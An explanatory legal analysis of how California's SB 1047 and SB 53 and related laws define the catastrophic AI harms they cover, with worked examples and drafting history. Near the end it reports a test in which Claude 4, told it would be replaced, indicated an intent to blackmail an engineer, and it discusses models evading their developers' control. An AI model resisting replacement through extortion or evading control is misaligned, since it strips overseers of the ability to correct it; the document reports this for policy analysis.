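# Which harms AI safety laws cover, and whether accidents and diffuse harms belong in them

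## What a law decides when it names the harms it covers

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to try to prevent the gravest harms those models could cause. The first American statute of this kind was *California SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed their own, and the European Union regulates the same class of models under its AI Act. Each law defines the harms it covers, which are only some of those a model can cause, and most of its duties to plan for, assess and report danger depend on that definition.

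Suppose a city's water utility lets an AI model control how much treatment chemical goes into the supply. The model misreads a faulty sensor and adds far too much, and 70 people die. The developer's lawyer must now determine whether the AI safety law applies, because the company may have to report the incident to the state within days, and because its safety plan perhaps should have covered the danger. The death toll alone doesn't settle this, because SB 53 covers a harm only if it meets five conditions.

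### Which models the law reaches

These laws cover only certain models, so a lawyer has to check the model before the harm. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators usually identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. SB 53 sets its threshold above 10^26 operations, counts later fine-tuning towards the total, and puts its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois use the same compute figure, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk from a tenth of that amount, but lets the developer rebut the presumption. Maldonado thinks the 10^26 figure has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration first used it in 2023, when no model on the market had reached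 it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to pass it in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold may cover many harmless models and still miss some dangerous ones, because developers can distil a large model's abilities into a smaller one that needs far less training.

### Five choices inside the definition

A severity threshold sets how bad a harm must be for the law to cover it. In SB 53 it is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property. New York's RAISE Act originally required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended act uses California's definition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More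 Closely with California Law*, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. An earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required "mass casualties", without giving a number, or $500 million of damage. Under all of these, a cyberattack that injures nobody can qualify on financial damage alone. A number gives developers something firm to plan around, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and under SB 53 exactly 50 deaths are too few. The cutoff is also firm only after a harm has happened. Before then, the developer has to judge whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" of a harm that large.

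Under the American laws, a harm must be large and must also have one of the listed kinds of cause. SB 53 lists three: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. That list is closed, whereas SB 1047 ended its list with a catch-all clause for other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53 requires both enough casualties or damage and an incident in which the model does one of the three listed things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a policy group, misleadingly joins the threshold and the categories with "or", as though any one of them were enough. The water case is difficult because nobody built a weapon and the model did not escape anyone's control, so the lawyer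 has to ask whether a human who dosed the water in that way would have committed a crime.

Often someone other than the developer is also involved in causing the harm, such as a customer who set the model up badly or a criminal who used it. Legislators therefore have to say how strong the causal link between the developer's work and the harm must be. SB 53 requires that the work "materially contribute" to the harm, a phrase the statute does not define. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used "caused or materially enabled". The RAISE Act text on the New York State Senate website also had a special rule for harm inflicted by an intervening human. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in causing it and the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, among other conditions. In American tort law, which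 covers civil wrongs, a substantial factor is roughly a cause that is more than remote or trivial, and it need not be the only cause. On that reading, "substantial factor" and "materially contribute" are probably close in strength, and most of the difference comes from the foreseeability condition, which would let a developer argue that nobody would have predicted what the criminal did. The Future of Privacy Forum points to the "probable consequence" wording when it describes New York's standard as the narrower one.

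SB 53 also requires the deaths or damage to arise from "a single incident", but it does not define an incident. If a model gives bad medical advice that kills one person in each of 60 towns over a year, a court could treat the faulty release as one incident or the deaths as sixty. Only the first reading would meet the threshold. SB 1047 was looser, at least for attacks on critical infrastructure, where a "series of cyberattacks" could count together. The single-incident requirement affects slow harms most. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers on society-wide risks and concluded that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate rather than arrive suddenly. The review did not judge how plausible each risk was, so its finding concerns the form these harms would take, not how likely they are.

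SB 53 excludes some harms, including those from lawful activity of the federal government and those from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage; otherwise, a single day's stock market losses after an AI failure could reach $1 billion alone. The exclusion most likely to matter in a weapons case covers information that the public can already get in substantially similar form, which limits the law to what the model adds. The other source must be something other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models), so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's gives the same answer.

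### Misuse, accident and diffuse harm

Legislators choose the harms a law covers from a much larger set that AI could cause. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts that larger set into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its terms have some standing with governments because more than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

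Malicious use, or misuse, means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, such as committing fraud, manipulating people, carrying out cyberattacks or getting help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions occur when a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. They range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. The 2026 edition discusses two of them, the effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Its scope is deliberately narrower than the 2025 edition's, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

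For legal purposes, "accident" and "diffuse harm" are plainer and more useful terms than "malfunctions" and "systemic risks". An accident is unintended harm from an AI model, whether through error, malfunction or the model acting outside its instructions, which closely matches "malfunctions". A diffuse harm is spread over so many people, events or years that no single incident is large. It matches "systemic risks" more loosely, because "diffuse" describes how a harm is spread and "systemic" describes where it comes from. The experts describe their three categories as "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and the same harm can be both misuse and diffuse. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Each of those cases is misuse, and together they are a diffuse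 harm.

The term "systemic risk" can also cause confusion because it has two nearly opposite meanings. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that come from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The EU AI Act, as quoted by Uuk and colleagues, defines them as risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the models themselves. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent therefore poses a systemic risk under the Act, but Bengio and colleagues would class this as a risk of malicious use.

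In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) divide the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that people who sort AI risks by intent often use only two categories, accident and misuse. Mass unemployment would fit badly in either, since it could happen without anyone intending it or anything breaking.

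In its findings in SB 53, the legislature attributes catastrophic risk to "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and its examples are AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The findings do not mention systemic risks in the experts' sense or plain unreliability, the kind of malfunction that poisoned the water.

### The mental states of criminal law

An unreliable model can still come under these laws through what may be called the penal-code category, which covers conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human had done it. Most serious crimes require a particular state of mind as well as a harmful act. The wording differs between states, and the line between recklessness and gross negligence blurs in some of them, but the grades are roughly these:

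- Intent. The person wants the result or, for many crimes, knows that it is practically certain to follow. A driver aims the car at a pedestrian.
- Recklessness. The person is aware of a serious and unjustified risk and takes it anyway. A driver races over a crossing that he can see is full of children.
- Gross or criminal negligence. The person fails to notice a serious risk that any reasonable person would have noticed, and the lapse is extreme. A driver travels for miles at night without headlights and never realises.
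- Ordinary negligence. The person falls short of reasonable care in a way that most people sometimes do. A driver glances at the radio and runs into the car ahead.

For AI laws, the important boundary is between gross and ordinary negligence. Ordinary negligence is seldom a crime but is the usual ground for a civil lawsuit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 cites the state's general rule on lack of ordinary care, section 1714(a) of the Civil Code. Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act limited their penal-code category to crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A model's error that would be ordinary negligence in a human therefore fell outside that category, no matter how many people it killed. Although the error would not be a covered harm, the families in the water case could still sue under the general rule, and SB 53 expressly leaves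 duties under other laws in place.

These grades are awkward to apply to a model because courts have no settled way to examine its state of mind, so the drafters put an imagined human in its place. But the outward act often does not show what that human would have known. A human operator who sent the same dose into the water supply might have been careless, or she might have seen an alarm and carried on. If the model's logs mention the alarm, a court would have to decide whether that text amounts to awareness, and SB 53 has no rule for deciding this.

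### The duties that depend on the definition

The lawyer's answer matters because legislators attach several quite different duties to the same few lines of text. SB 53, whose term for covered harm is "catastrophic risk", has most of them:

- A safety framework is the developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Large developers must publish one, comply with it and review it at least once a year.
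- Risk assessments apply the plan to particular models. Large developers must publish summaries when they release a new model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries about models in internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.
- Incident reports go to the same office within 15 days after a developer discovers a "critical safety incident", the statute's term for an event that developers must report. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
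- Whistleblower protection forbids developers to silence or punish employees responsible for safety risks who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the statute.
- Liability is the money a developer may have to pay. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that, for example, fails to report an incident or to follow its own framework.

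That last penalty punishes breaches of paperwork and process requirements, whether or not anyone is harmed. Legislators can also tie liability to the harm itself. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of "critical harm", the bill's term for the harms it covered. The commentator thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that the attorney general could have sought fines where a failure to take reasonable care caused or materially enabled such harm. Developers would therefore have had to use the definition to work out which harms they could be fined for, as well as which to plan for.

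## California's vetoed SB 1047: weapons, cyberattacks, crimes and a catch-all

SB 1047 never took effect, but the later American statutes reuse much of its definition of critical harm. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times. They passed it at the end of August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

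### The final text

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) contains the version that went to the governor. It applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and to copies and modified versions of them. A critical harm was any of four things that such a model "caused or materially enabled":

- Weapons. Somebody creates or uses a CBRN weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
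- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The attacks cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them.
- Crimes by the model. With limited human oversight, the model kills or badly injures people or damages or takes property, and the total reaches mass casualties or $500 million. The conduct must be something that would be a crime if a human had committed it. The crime must be in California's Penal Code and must require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting such a crime counts too, as does aiding and abetting it.
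- Anything else as bad. The catch-all clause adds "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The weapons category counted only casualties, so a radioactive device that killed nobody but left a city centre unusable for years would not have qualified under it, whatever the damage cost. The cyberattack category was broader in the targets it covered, since critical infrastructure meant any system whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy or public health in the state. But a model that explained only in general terms how such attacks work would not have given "precise instructions".

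The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model. A smaller model that gave the same answer would have counted as such a source, an excuse that SB 53 later ruled out. As in SB 53, harm from the model combined with other software did not count unless the model contributed materially. Finally, the bill excluded harms unconnected with the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model, but this seems to add little to the requirement that the model caused or materially enabled the harm.

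The bill forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of such harm, for example because someone stole the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or because the model acted without a user's request. A near miss could therefore be reportable, but only if it increased the risk of a covered harm.

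### How the definition changed between drafts

In March 2024 the bill used the term "hazardous capability", meaning the capability of a model to be used to enable one of the listed harms. The Senate Judiciary Committee analysed that version in April. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a rewrite around "critical harm", in an analysis titled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at its hearing, as the CalMatters transcript records. The main changes were these:

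| | March | June 5 | Committee rewrite, June 18 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | $500 million, in one incident or several related ones | Mass casualties or $500 million, in one incident or several related ones | Mass casualties or $500 million; the model attacks or gives precise instructions |
| Conduct by the model | Any crime, if a human did it | Any Penal Code violation, for a human with the necessary mental state | A serious or violent felony, for a human with the requisite mental state | A Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
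| Catch-all | Comparably severe "threats" | Grave "threats" | Grave "harms" | Grave "harms" |
| Help available elsewhere | Harm counts only if much harder to cause without the model | Same as March | Harm from publicly accessible information does not count | Same, if an ordinary person can reasonably get it from another source |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, thought the $500 million figure was too high and hard for developers to estimate in early testing. It asked legislators to remove the figure and to count property damage in the weapons category. They did neither, but they did add mass casualties as an alternative to the damage figure for cyberattacks and crimes. Under the March wording, a cyberattack or crime that killed a thousand people but damaged nothing fell outside both categories, and only the catch-all could have covered the deaths.

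The exclusion for help available elsewhere was harder to fix. In the early drafts, a harm counted only if it would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model. This makes sense for misuse, where the worry is that a model gives a criminal an advantage, but it works badly when the model itself does the harm. The Assembly committee gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which might not count because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. The test suits accidents even less, because nobody was trying to cause the harm and so there is no other method to compare. The committee therefore limited the exclusion to information, but admitted that its solution was "imperfect", partly because information online might have come from another advanced AI. The final text mostly deals with that problem by requiring that the information be available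 from a source other than a covered model.

Legislators also changed which crimes the bill covered. The Penal Code lists serious and violent felonies, and courts use these lists mainly in sentencing. They include murder, arson and robbery but leave out most fraud. Under the June rewrite, a $500 million fraud carried out by a model would probably have fallen outside the penal-code category. The final text restored coverage of such fraud and replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which is easier to satisfy when a person starts a model on a task and seldom checks on it.

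A late amendment made the definition of critical harm more important. According to the think tank Brookings, the bill originally would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. After the amendment, which the AI company Anthropic had requested, he could have sued only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. A dispute over what counted as critical harm would then have decided whether the state had a case.

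### Borrowing crimes from the Penal Code

Applying the penal-code category takes several steps. Suppose a company lets a model manage payments with hardly any supervision, and the model moves $600 million from customers' accounts into the company's own.

1. Check the oversight. Nobody approved the transfers, so the model acted with limited human oversight.
2. Check the result. The customers lost money, which is a loss of property.
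3. Replace the model with a human employee who makes the same transfers, and look for a matching crime in the Penal Code. Theft is the obvious candidate.
4. Check the mental state that the crime requires. Theft requires an intent to take what belongs to someone else, so it is the right sort of crime.
5. Add up the damage, which is above $500 million.

The third step raises the same problem as the operator in the water case, because the transfers alone do not show what the employee intended. She committed theft if she meant to keep the money for the company, but if she confused two account numbers, the same loss is not a critical harm under this category.

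Drafters still have good reasons to define harms by existing crimes. Courts have spent generations settling what murder and theft mean, whereas they would have to interpret a new phrase such as "dangerous AI conduct" from scratch. Developers also get fair notice, because they can look up the offences before they write a safety plan. Legislators have already agreed that the conduct is wrong, so they need not debate which acts by a machine are bad enough to regulate. Existing crimes also have an advantage over a list of technologies because most crimes do not depend on the method. A drafter who includes murder doesn't have to guess whether a model will kill with a drone or a forged prescription.

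However, many California crimes are outside the Penal Code. Most drug offences are in the Health and Safety Code, and securities fraud is in the Corporations Code. A model that manipulated a stock market would have qualified only if its conduct also matched a crime in the Penal Code, such as theft by false pretences.

A larger problem is that a model has no mental state in law. Courts attribute knowledge and intent to corporations through the people who work for them, but when a model acts alone there is no such person. Aiding and abetting raises the same problem, because in California it requires knowing the criminal's purpose and intending to help. It is hard to say what would count as knowledge or intent in a model that answers a fraudster's questions.

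The June drafts avoided this problem by asking whether the conduct would be a crime if a human did it with the state of mind that the crime requires. Taken literally, this test could have covered almost any fatal accident, because nearly every way of killing someone is murder if the killer intends the death. The final text drops those words and doesn't specify what the imagined human knows or wants. The more natural reading is that it requires some evidence of intent, recklessness or gross negligence in what the model did, since conduct doesn't "constitute" theft without the intent to steal. A court could perhaps still assume the mental state and consider only the type of crime.

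On that reading, accidents caused by ordinary negligence would probably have fallen outside the category even without the words about intent, recklessness and gross negligence. California's Penal Code generally defines a crime as an act combined with intent or criminal negligence, and it excuses people who do harm by accident without culpable negligence. The worst accidents would still have been covered, because a grossly negligent killing can be involuntary manslaughter.

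This limit suits criminal law, where courts must decide whom to punish, but nobody proposes to punish the model. SB 1047 already judged the developer's fault by whether it had taken reasonable care. The penal-code category added a second test of fault and applied it to the model, whose blameworthiness has little bearing on whether the developer should have prevented the harm. The limit does have a practical defence, which is that without it, any sufficiently expensive failure of software containing a covered model might have counted, and developers would have had to plan for ordinary bugs in their customers' systems. Negligence and product liability law already deal with many of those failures.

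### The dispute over the catch-all

The catch-all was the only part of SB 1047 that could have covered a large accident caused by ordinary negligence, or a kind of disaster nobody had foreseen. It appeared in every version from March to the final text. But most of the public argument was about how broad the definition or the bill was as a whole.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, Wiener argued for a broad bill by saying that nobody knew what future frontier models would be able to do, so the largest of them needed reasonable guardrails. The analysis also quotes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who warned that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for "concrete harms" to appear. Neither was defending the catch-all in particular, but their argument supports it well, because a closed list written in 2024 would contain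 only the dangers that people could name then.

Industry groups thought the bill already required developers to anticipate too many hypothetical harms. The trade group Chamber of Progress (2024) wanted regulation that "addresses specific harms" and said the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction" about machines run amok. It also told the Senate committee that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm". CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, called the bill's standards and definitions "vague, overbroad and impractical". The California Chamber's *Request for Veto* (2024) objected to liability "regardless of culpability". That objection is hard to reconcile with the final text, which required reasonable care and did not make developers guarantee a good outcome.

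A coalition letter published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024) argued that "critical harms" was too broad because it covered automated phishing campaigns as well as weapons of mass destruction. But a phishing campaign would have qualified only if it caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Such a campaign would probably have been covered as fraud or theft under the penal-code category even without the catch-all, so the example gives no reason to delete the catch-all.

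Other critics objected to the named harms themselves. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* called them "entirely theoretical" because no third party had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. But a law limited to harms that had already happened would have had to omit AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, the danger that almost everyone ranks first. The Senate committee's staff answered a similar claim from Chamber of Progress by citing public warnings from the heads of the leading AI companies.

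Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicted in a comment to readers that if lawmakers created liability for catastrophic risks alone, enterprising lawyers would "erode definitional walls" until a huge range of normal things became critical harms. His prediction applies to any definition, but a catch-all would be the easiest part to stretch, and SB 1047 instructed courts to construe the bill "liberally". Lawyers would have had less room to stretch it because the bill left enforcement to the attorney general and the catch-all covered only harms of comparable severity. Courts also tend to read such clauses in light of the items listed before them. Another commenter replied to Ball that someone must bear the loss, and that an injured bystander who had no contract with the developer could have done less than the developer to prevent it.

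The best argument against the catch-all is probably that developers cannot test for a harm nobody has named. SB 1047 required them to write a procedure for testing whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer can test whether its model helps with nerve agents, but an auditor would have little basis for deciding whether it had tried hard enough to find unnamed harms. Reporting is easier because the incident has already happened and the developer only has to judge how serious it is. A legislature could therefore keep a catch-all for incident reports and use a closed list for testing, although SB 1047 used one definition for both.

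### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. In his view, it imposed stringent standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He did not mention the catch-all, the penal-code category or the $500 million threshold.

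Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom found the bill too broad and wanted a future one to focus only on high-risk deployments. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill was too broad because it covered large models doing simple work, but also too narrow because it left out small models doing dangerous work.

If legislators had followed the governor's point about deployment, they would have had to cover different harms. SB 1047 based coverage on how large a harm was and how it came about, whereas a deployment-based law would base it on where the system is used. Such a law would cover the poisoning caused by a faulty sensor even though it was an accident, because a water plant is a high-risk environment whatever a human operator in the model's place would have been thinking. It would also cover some diffuse harms, such as large numbers of wrongful refusals of loans or medical treatment.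 On this point, the veto message supports covering a wider set of harms than the bill did.

Elsewhere, though, Newsom wanted regulation based on "empirical evidence and science", and he praised more than a dozen bills he had just signed because they dealt with "specific, known risks". Nobody can show empirical evidence for a harm that no one has yet imagined, so this standard leaves little room for a catch-all. He also listed deepfakes, misinformation, online privacy and disruption of the workforce among the risks that the legislature had addressed that year. Most of these are diffuse harms, and he seems to have been content for separate laws to handle them. That can work for harms that legislators already recognise, but it leaves new kinds of harm uncovered until legislators pass laws for them.

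His complaint about basic functions has a weakness too. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know where customers will use it, and the same model may draft emails for one customer and run a pumping station for another. A law based on deployment would have to put much of the burden on those customers, or make developers keep track of them. SB 1047 would have required developers to check before release whether a model could cause a few extreme harms, which they can do without knowing who the customers are.

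A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold and also applies regardless of where a model is deployed. SB 53 drops the catch-all and cuts the crimes to a short list, though Newsom had asked for neither change in his veto message.

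## California's SB 53: a closed list of three kinds of cause

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, just over three months after the veto, and Newsom signed it on September 29. It requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and doesn't ban the release of any model.

The definition of covered harm had two main versions that summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, deals with the broader one. A second analysis with the same title, for a September 11 hearing, deals with the version that became law.

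### The definition

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a very large harm. The risk must be that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to damage or loss of property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must also arise from a single incident that involves the model doing one of these things:

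- Weapons. The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- Attacks and crimes. With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft includes theft by false pretense, which means getting property by lying.
- Evasion. The model evades the control of its developer or user.

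SB 53's weapons category applies even if a terrorist directs the model at every step, but its category for attacks and crimes applies only if nobody meaningfully supervises the model. Suppose a gang has a model write ransomware, picks the targets itself and shuts down enough hospitals to cause $2 billion of damage. The gang was supervising the model, so the attack is probably outside the definition. If the gang had told the model to find its own victims and left it running, the same damage would probably count. The statute doesn't define "meaningful" oversight, so a court could perhaps read it as oversight by somebody who is trying to prevent harm, which would bring the supervised attack within the definition. SB 1047 would have covered the supervised attack if the model had given precise instructions for it and the hospitals were critical infrastructure.

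The four named crimes all require more than carelessness. In California, murder requires malice, which a court can infer from a conscious disregard for human life. Theft and extortion require intent, and assault requires a deliberate act. SB 1047 also covered crimes of gross negligence, such as involuntary manslaughter, but SB 53 does not. The 70 deaths in the water case therefore fall in this category only if the imagined human operator knew that the dose endangered lives and sent it anyway.

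An accident can qualify most easily under the evasion category, because that category doesn't require a crime or any particular state of mind. The statute requires only that the incident involve a model evading control, and does not expressly require that the evasion cause the deaths. But the category doesn't cover a model that merely does an assigned task badly, because that model hasn't evaded its operators' control.

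### The exclusions

The legislature added four exclusions. The committee's September analysis lists most of them among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", without giving a separate reason for each. Some of the reasons are clear from a July letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked for a narrower definition. They wanted it to leave out three things, all of which became exclusions: publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation", which probably means federal operations.

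A risk does not count if it comes from information that is already public in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is based on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what older technologies already allowed, which is small when a model repeats a page from a textbook. After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice on frontier AI, and their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The committee quotes the report's advice that policymakers ask whether models pose risks beyond those of, for example, search engines.

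The exclusion shouldn't cancel the weapons category, because the committee was worried about models doing more than repeating public information. A search engine might point somebody to articles about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can combine what the articles contain and guide the person through making such a pathogen. That guidance may not be public in any similar form, even if every fact in it is. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model explains a public protocol to a novice who could never have followed the original. A developer could argue that the information is substantially the same, even though the explanation made it dangerous.

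**Lawful activity of the federal government** is excluded from the definition of catastrophic risk. The military could use a frontier model in an operation that kills more than 50 people, and an intelligence agency could use one to carry out cyberattacks. Without the exclusion, a developer that sold to either might have to treat ordinary national security work as a catastrophic risk and publish a summary of its assessment. States also have little power to regulate the federal government, and the July version of the bill already did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract. Because the exclusion covers only lawful activity, a developer may occasionally have to judge whether a military operation is legal.

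**Harm to which the model did not materially contribute.** This exclusion applies when a model causes harm in combination with other software. It seems redundant, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. It probably exists to reassure developers, whose customers build models into larger products that can fail for other reasons. In September the trade groups were still asking the legislature to exempt developers from duties for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the enacted definition has no such exclusion.

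The July amendments to SB 53 defined property as "tangible or intangible", which would naturally include shares, but the September amendments excluded falls in share value from the damage total. One good reason is that counting them would often count the same loss twice. If a model wrecks a $600 million factory, the owner's shares may also fall by about $600 million, and the two together would pass the $1 billion threshold although only one factory is gone. The exclusion covers only equity, so money that a model steals from bank accounts still counts.

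### How "dangerous capability" disappeared

In the July 8 version, the categories were part of a separate definition of "dangerous capability", and a catastrophic risk was a sufficiently large harm from an incident involving such a capability. The two versions compare as follows:

| | July 8 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, leaving out equity value |
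| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model can conduct or assist in one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Weapons and evasion | The model can do either | The model does either |
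| Exclusions in the definition | None | Four |

The trade groups complained that "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability" overlapped and were confusing together. Merging two of the terms simplified the bill, but developers could have tested for a dangerous capability without estimating how many people it might kill. The committee's July amendments would have required developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, disclose whether a new model had reached them, and tell the attorney general the first time one did. Under the enacted law, developers set thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", so they have to connect a capability to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage before any duty applies. They no longer have to report a model just because it reaches a threshold.

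Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" matters most for diffuse harms. If an unsupervised model tricked a million people out of $1,500 each over a year, the $1.5 billion fraud would have been one scheme under the July wording. Under the enacted wording, a developer could argue that it was a million small incidents. The trade groups were right that the July wording made the bill much broader. They also called it "contradictory" because it listed single incidents alongside schemes, but incidents, schemes and courses of conduct were alternatives, so they didn't conflict.

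The July reference to serious or violent felonies would have covered arson. If an unsupervised model deliberately burned down $1 billion of empty warehouses today, the fire would count only if the incident also involved a cyberattack, an evasion of control or one of the four named crimes. The committee added murder and assault by name in July, so the most obvious violent crimes stayed on the list after the general reference to felonies was removed.

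In July the committee also widened the definition in one respect, lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 without explaining why. The rest of the wording for the weapons category hardly changed, so the enacted law covers smaller weapons attacks than the July 8 version did.

Malfunctions are less prominent in the enacted text than in the July version. The July version would have required developers to describe how they tested for catastrophic risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of their developer or user. The enacted list of what a safety framework must describe has no such item, and malfunctions appear only in the legislature's findings. The wording of those findings also became more cautious, changing from "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from malicious uses and malfunctions to "there is concern" about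 those risks.

### The evidence the state had

The working group described a much wider set of risks than the statute covers. According to *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance*, a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the group sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions included unreliability and algorithmic bias as well as loss of control. Systemic risks included disruption of the labour market, concentration of the AI industry and damage to the environment. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, also mentions disinformation.

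However, Bommasani and colleagues say in their executive summary that the report does not cover AI's effects on work, the environmental impact of data centres or the full range of misuse. They leave these topics for further work and do not endorse any bill. So the report shows that the state knew about the wider harms, but it is weak evidence that the experts wanted a law like SB 53 to cover them.

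The committee's staff used the same three types of risk in both analyses and also compared the evidence for different risks. They wrote that deepfakes, bias, unreliability, privacy violations and the displacement of workers had already had real-world effects. They called more speculative risks, such as widespread social harm by malicious actors and loss of human control over AI, "less-established". SB 53 mostly covers the speculative kind. Newsom had asked for regulation based on evidence, but the strength of the evidence can't explain why legislators chose the listed harms, which are alike in how bad they would be.

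The evidence for the listed harms came from experiments, and it was suggestive but not strong:

- For biological weapons, the staff cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots for an hour. The chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens, described how to make them and named DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The exercise showed what the chatbots would tell people, and nobody tried to make anything. Some of the information may also have been public already, in which case SB 53 would exclude it.
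- For chemical weapons, they cited researchers who altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it favoured toxic molecules. It generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. But this was a specialised system from 2022, and SB 53 covers only general-purpose models above the compute threshold.
- For extortion, they cited an Anthropic test of Claude 4. The model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The July analysis says that the model "blackmailed the engineer", and the September one corrects this to say that it indicated an intent to.

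Bommasani and colleagues had defended this kind of evidence, arguing that evidence-based policy should use predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harms. That seems right for pandemics, since a state that waited for an observed case would act too late. But it also supports planning for large accidents, which experts can simulate just as well.

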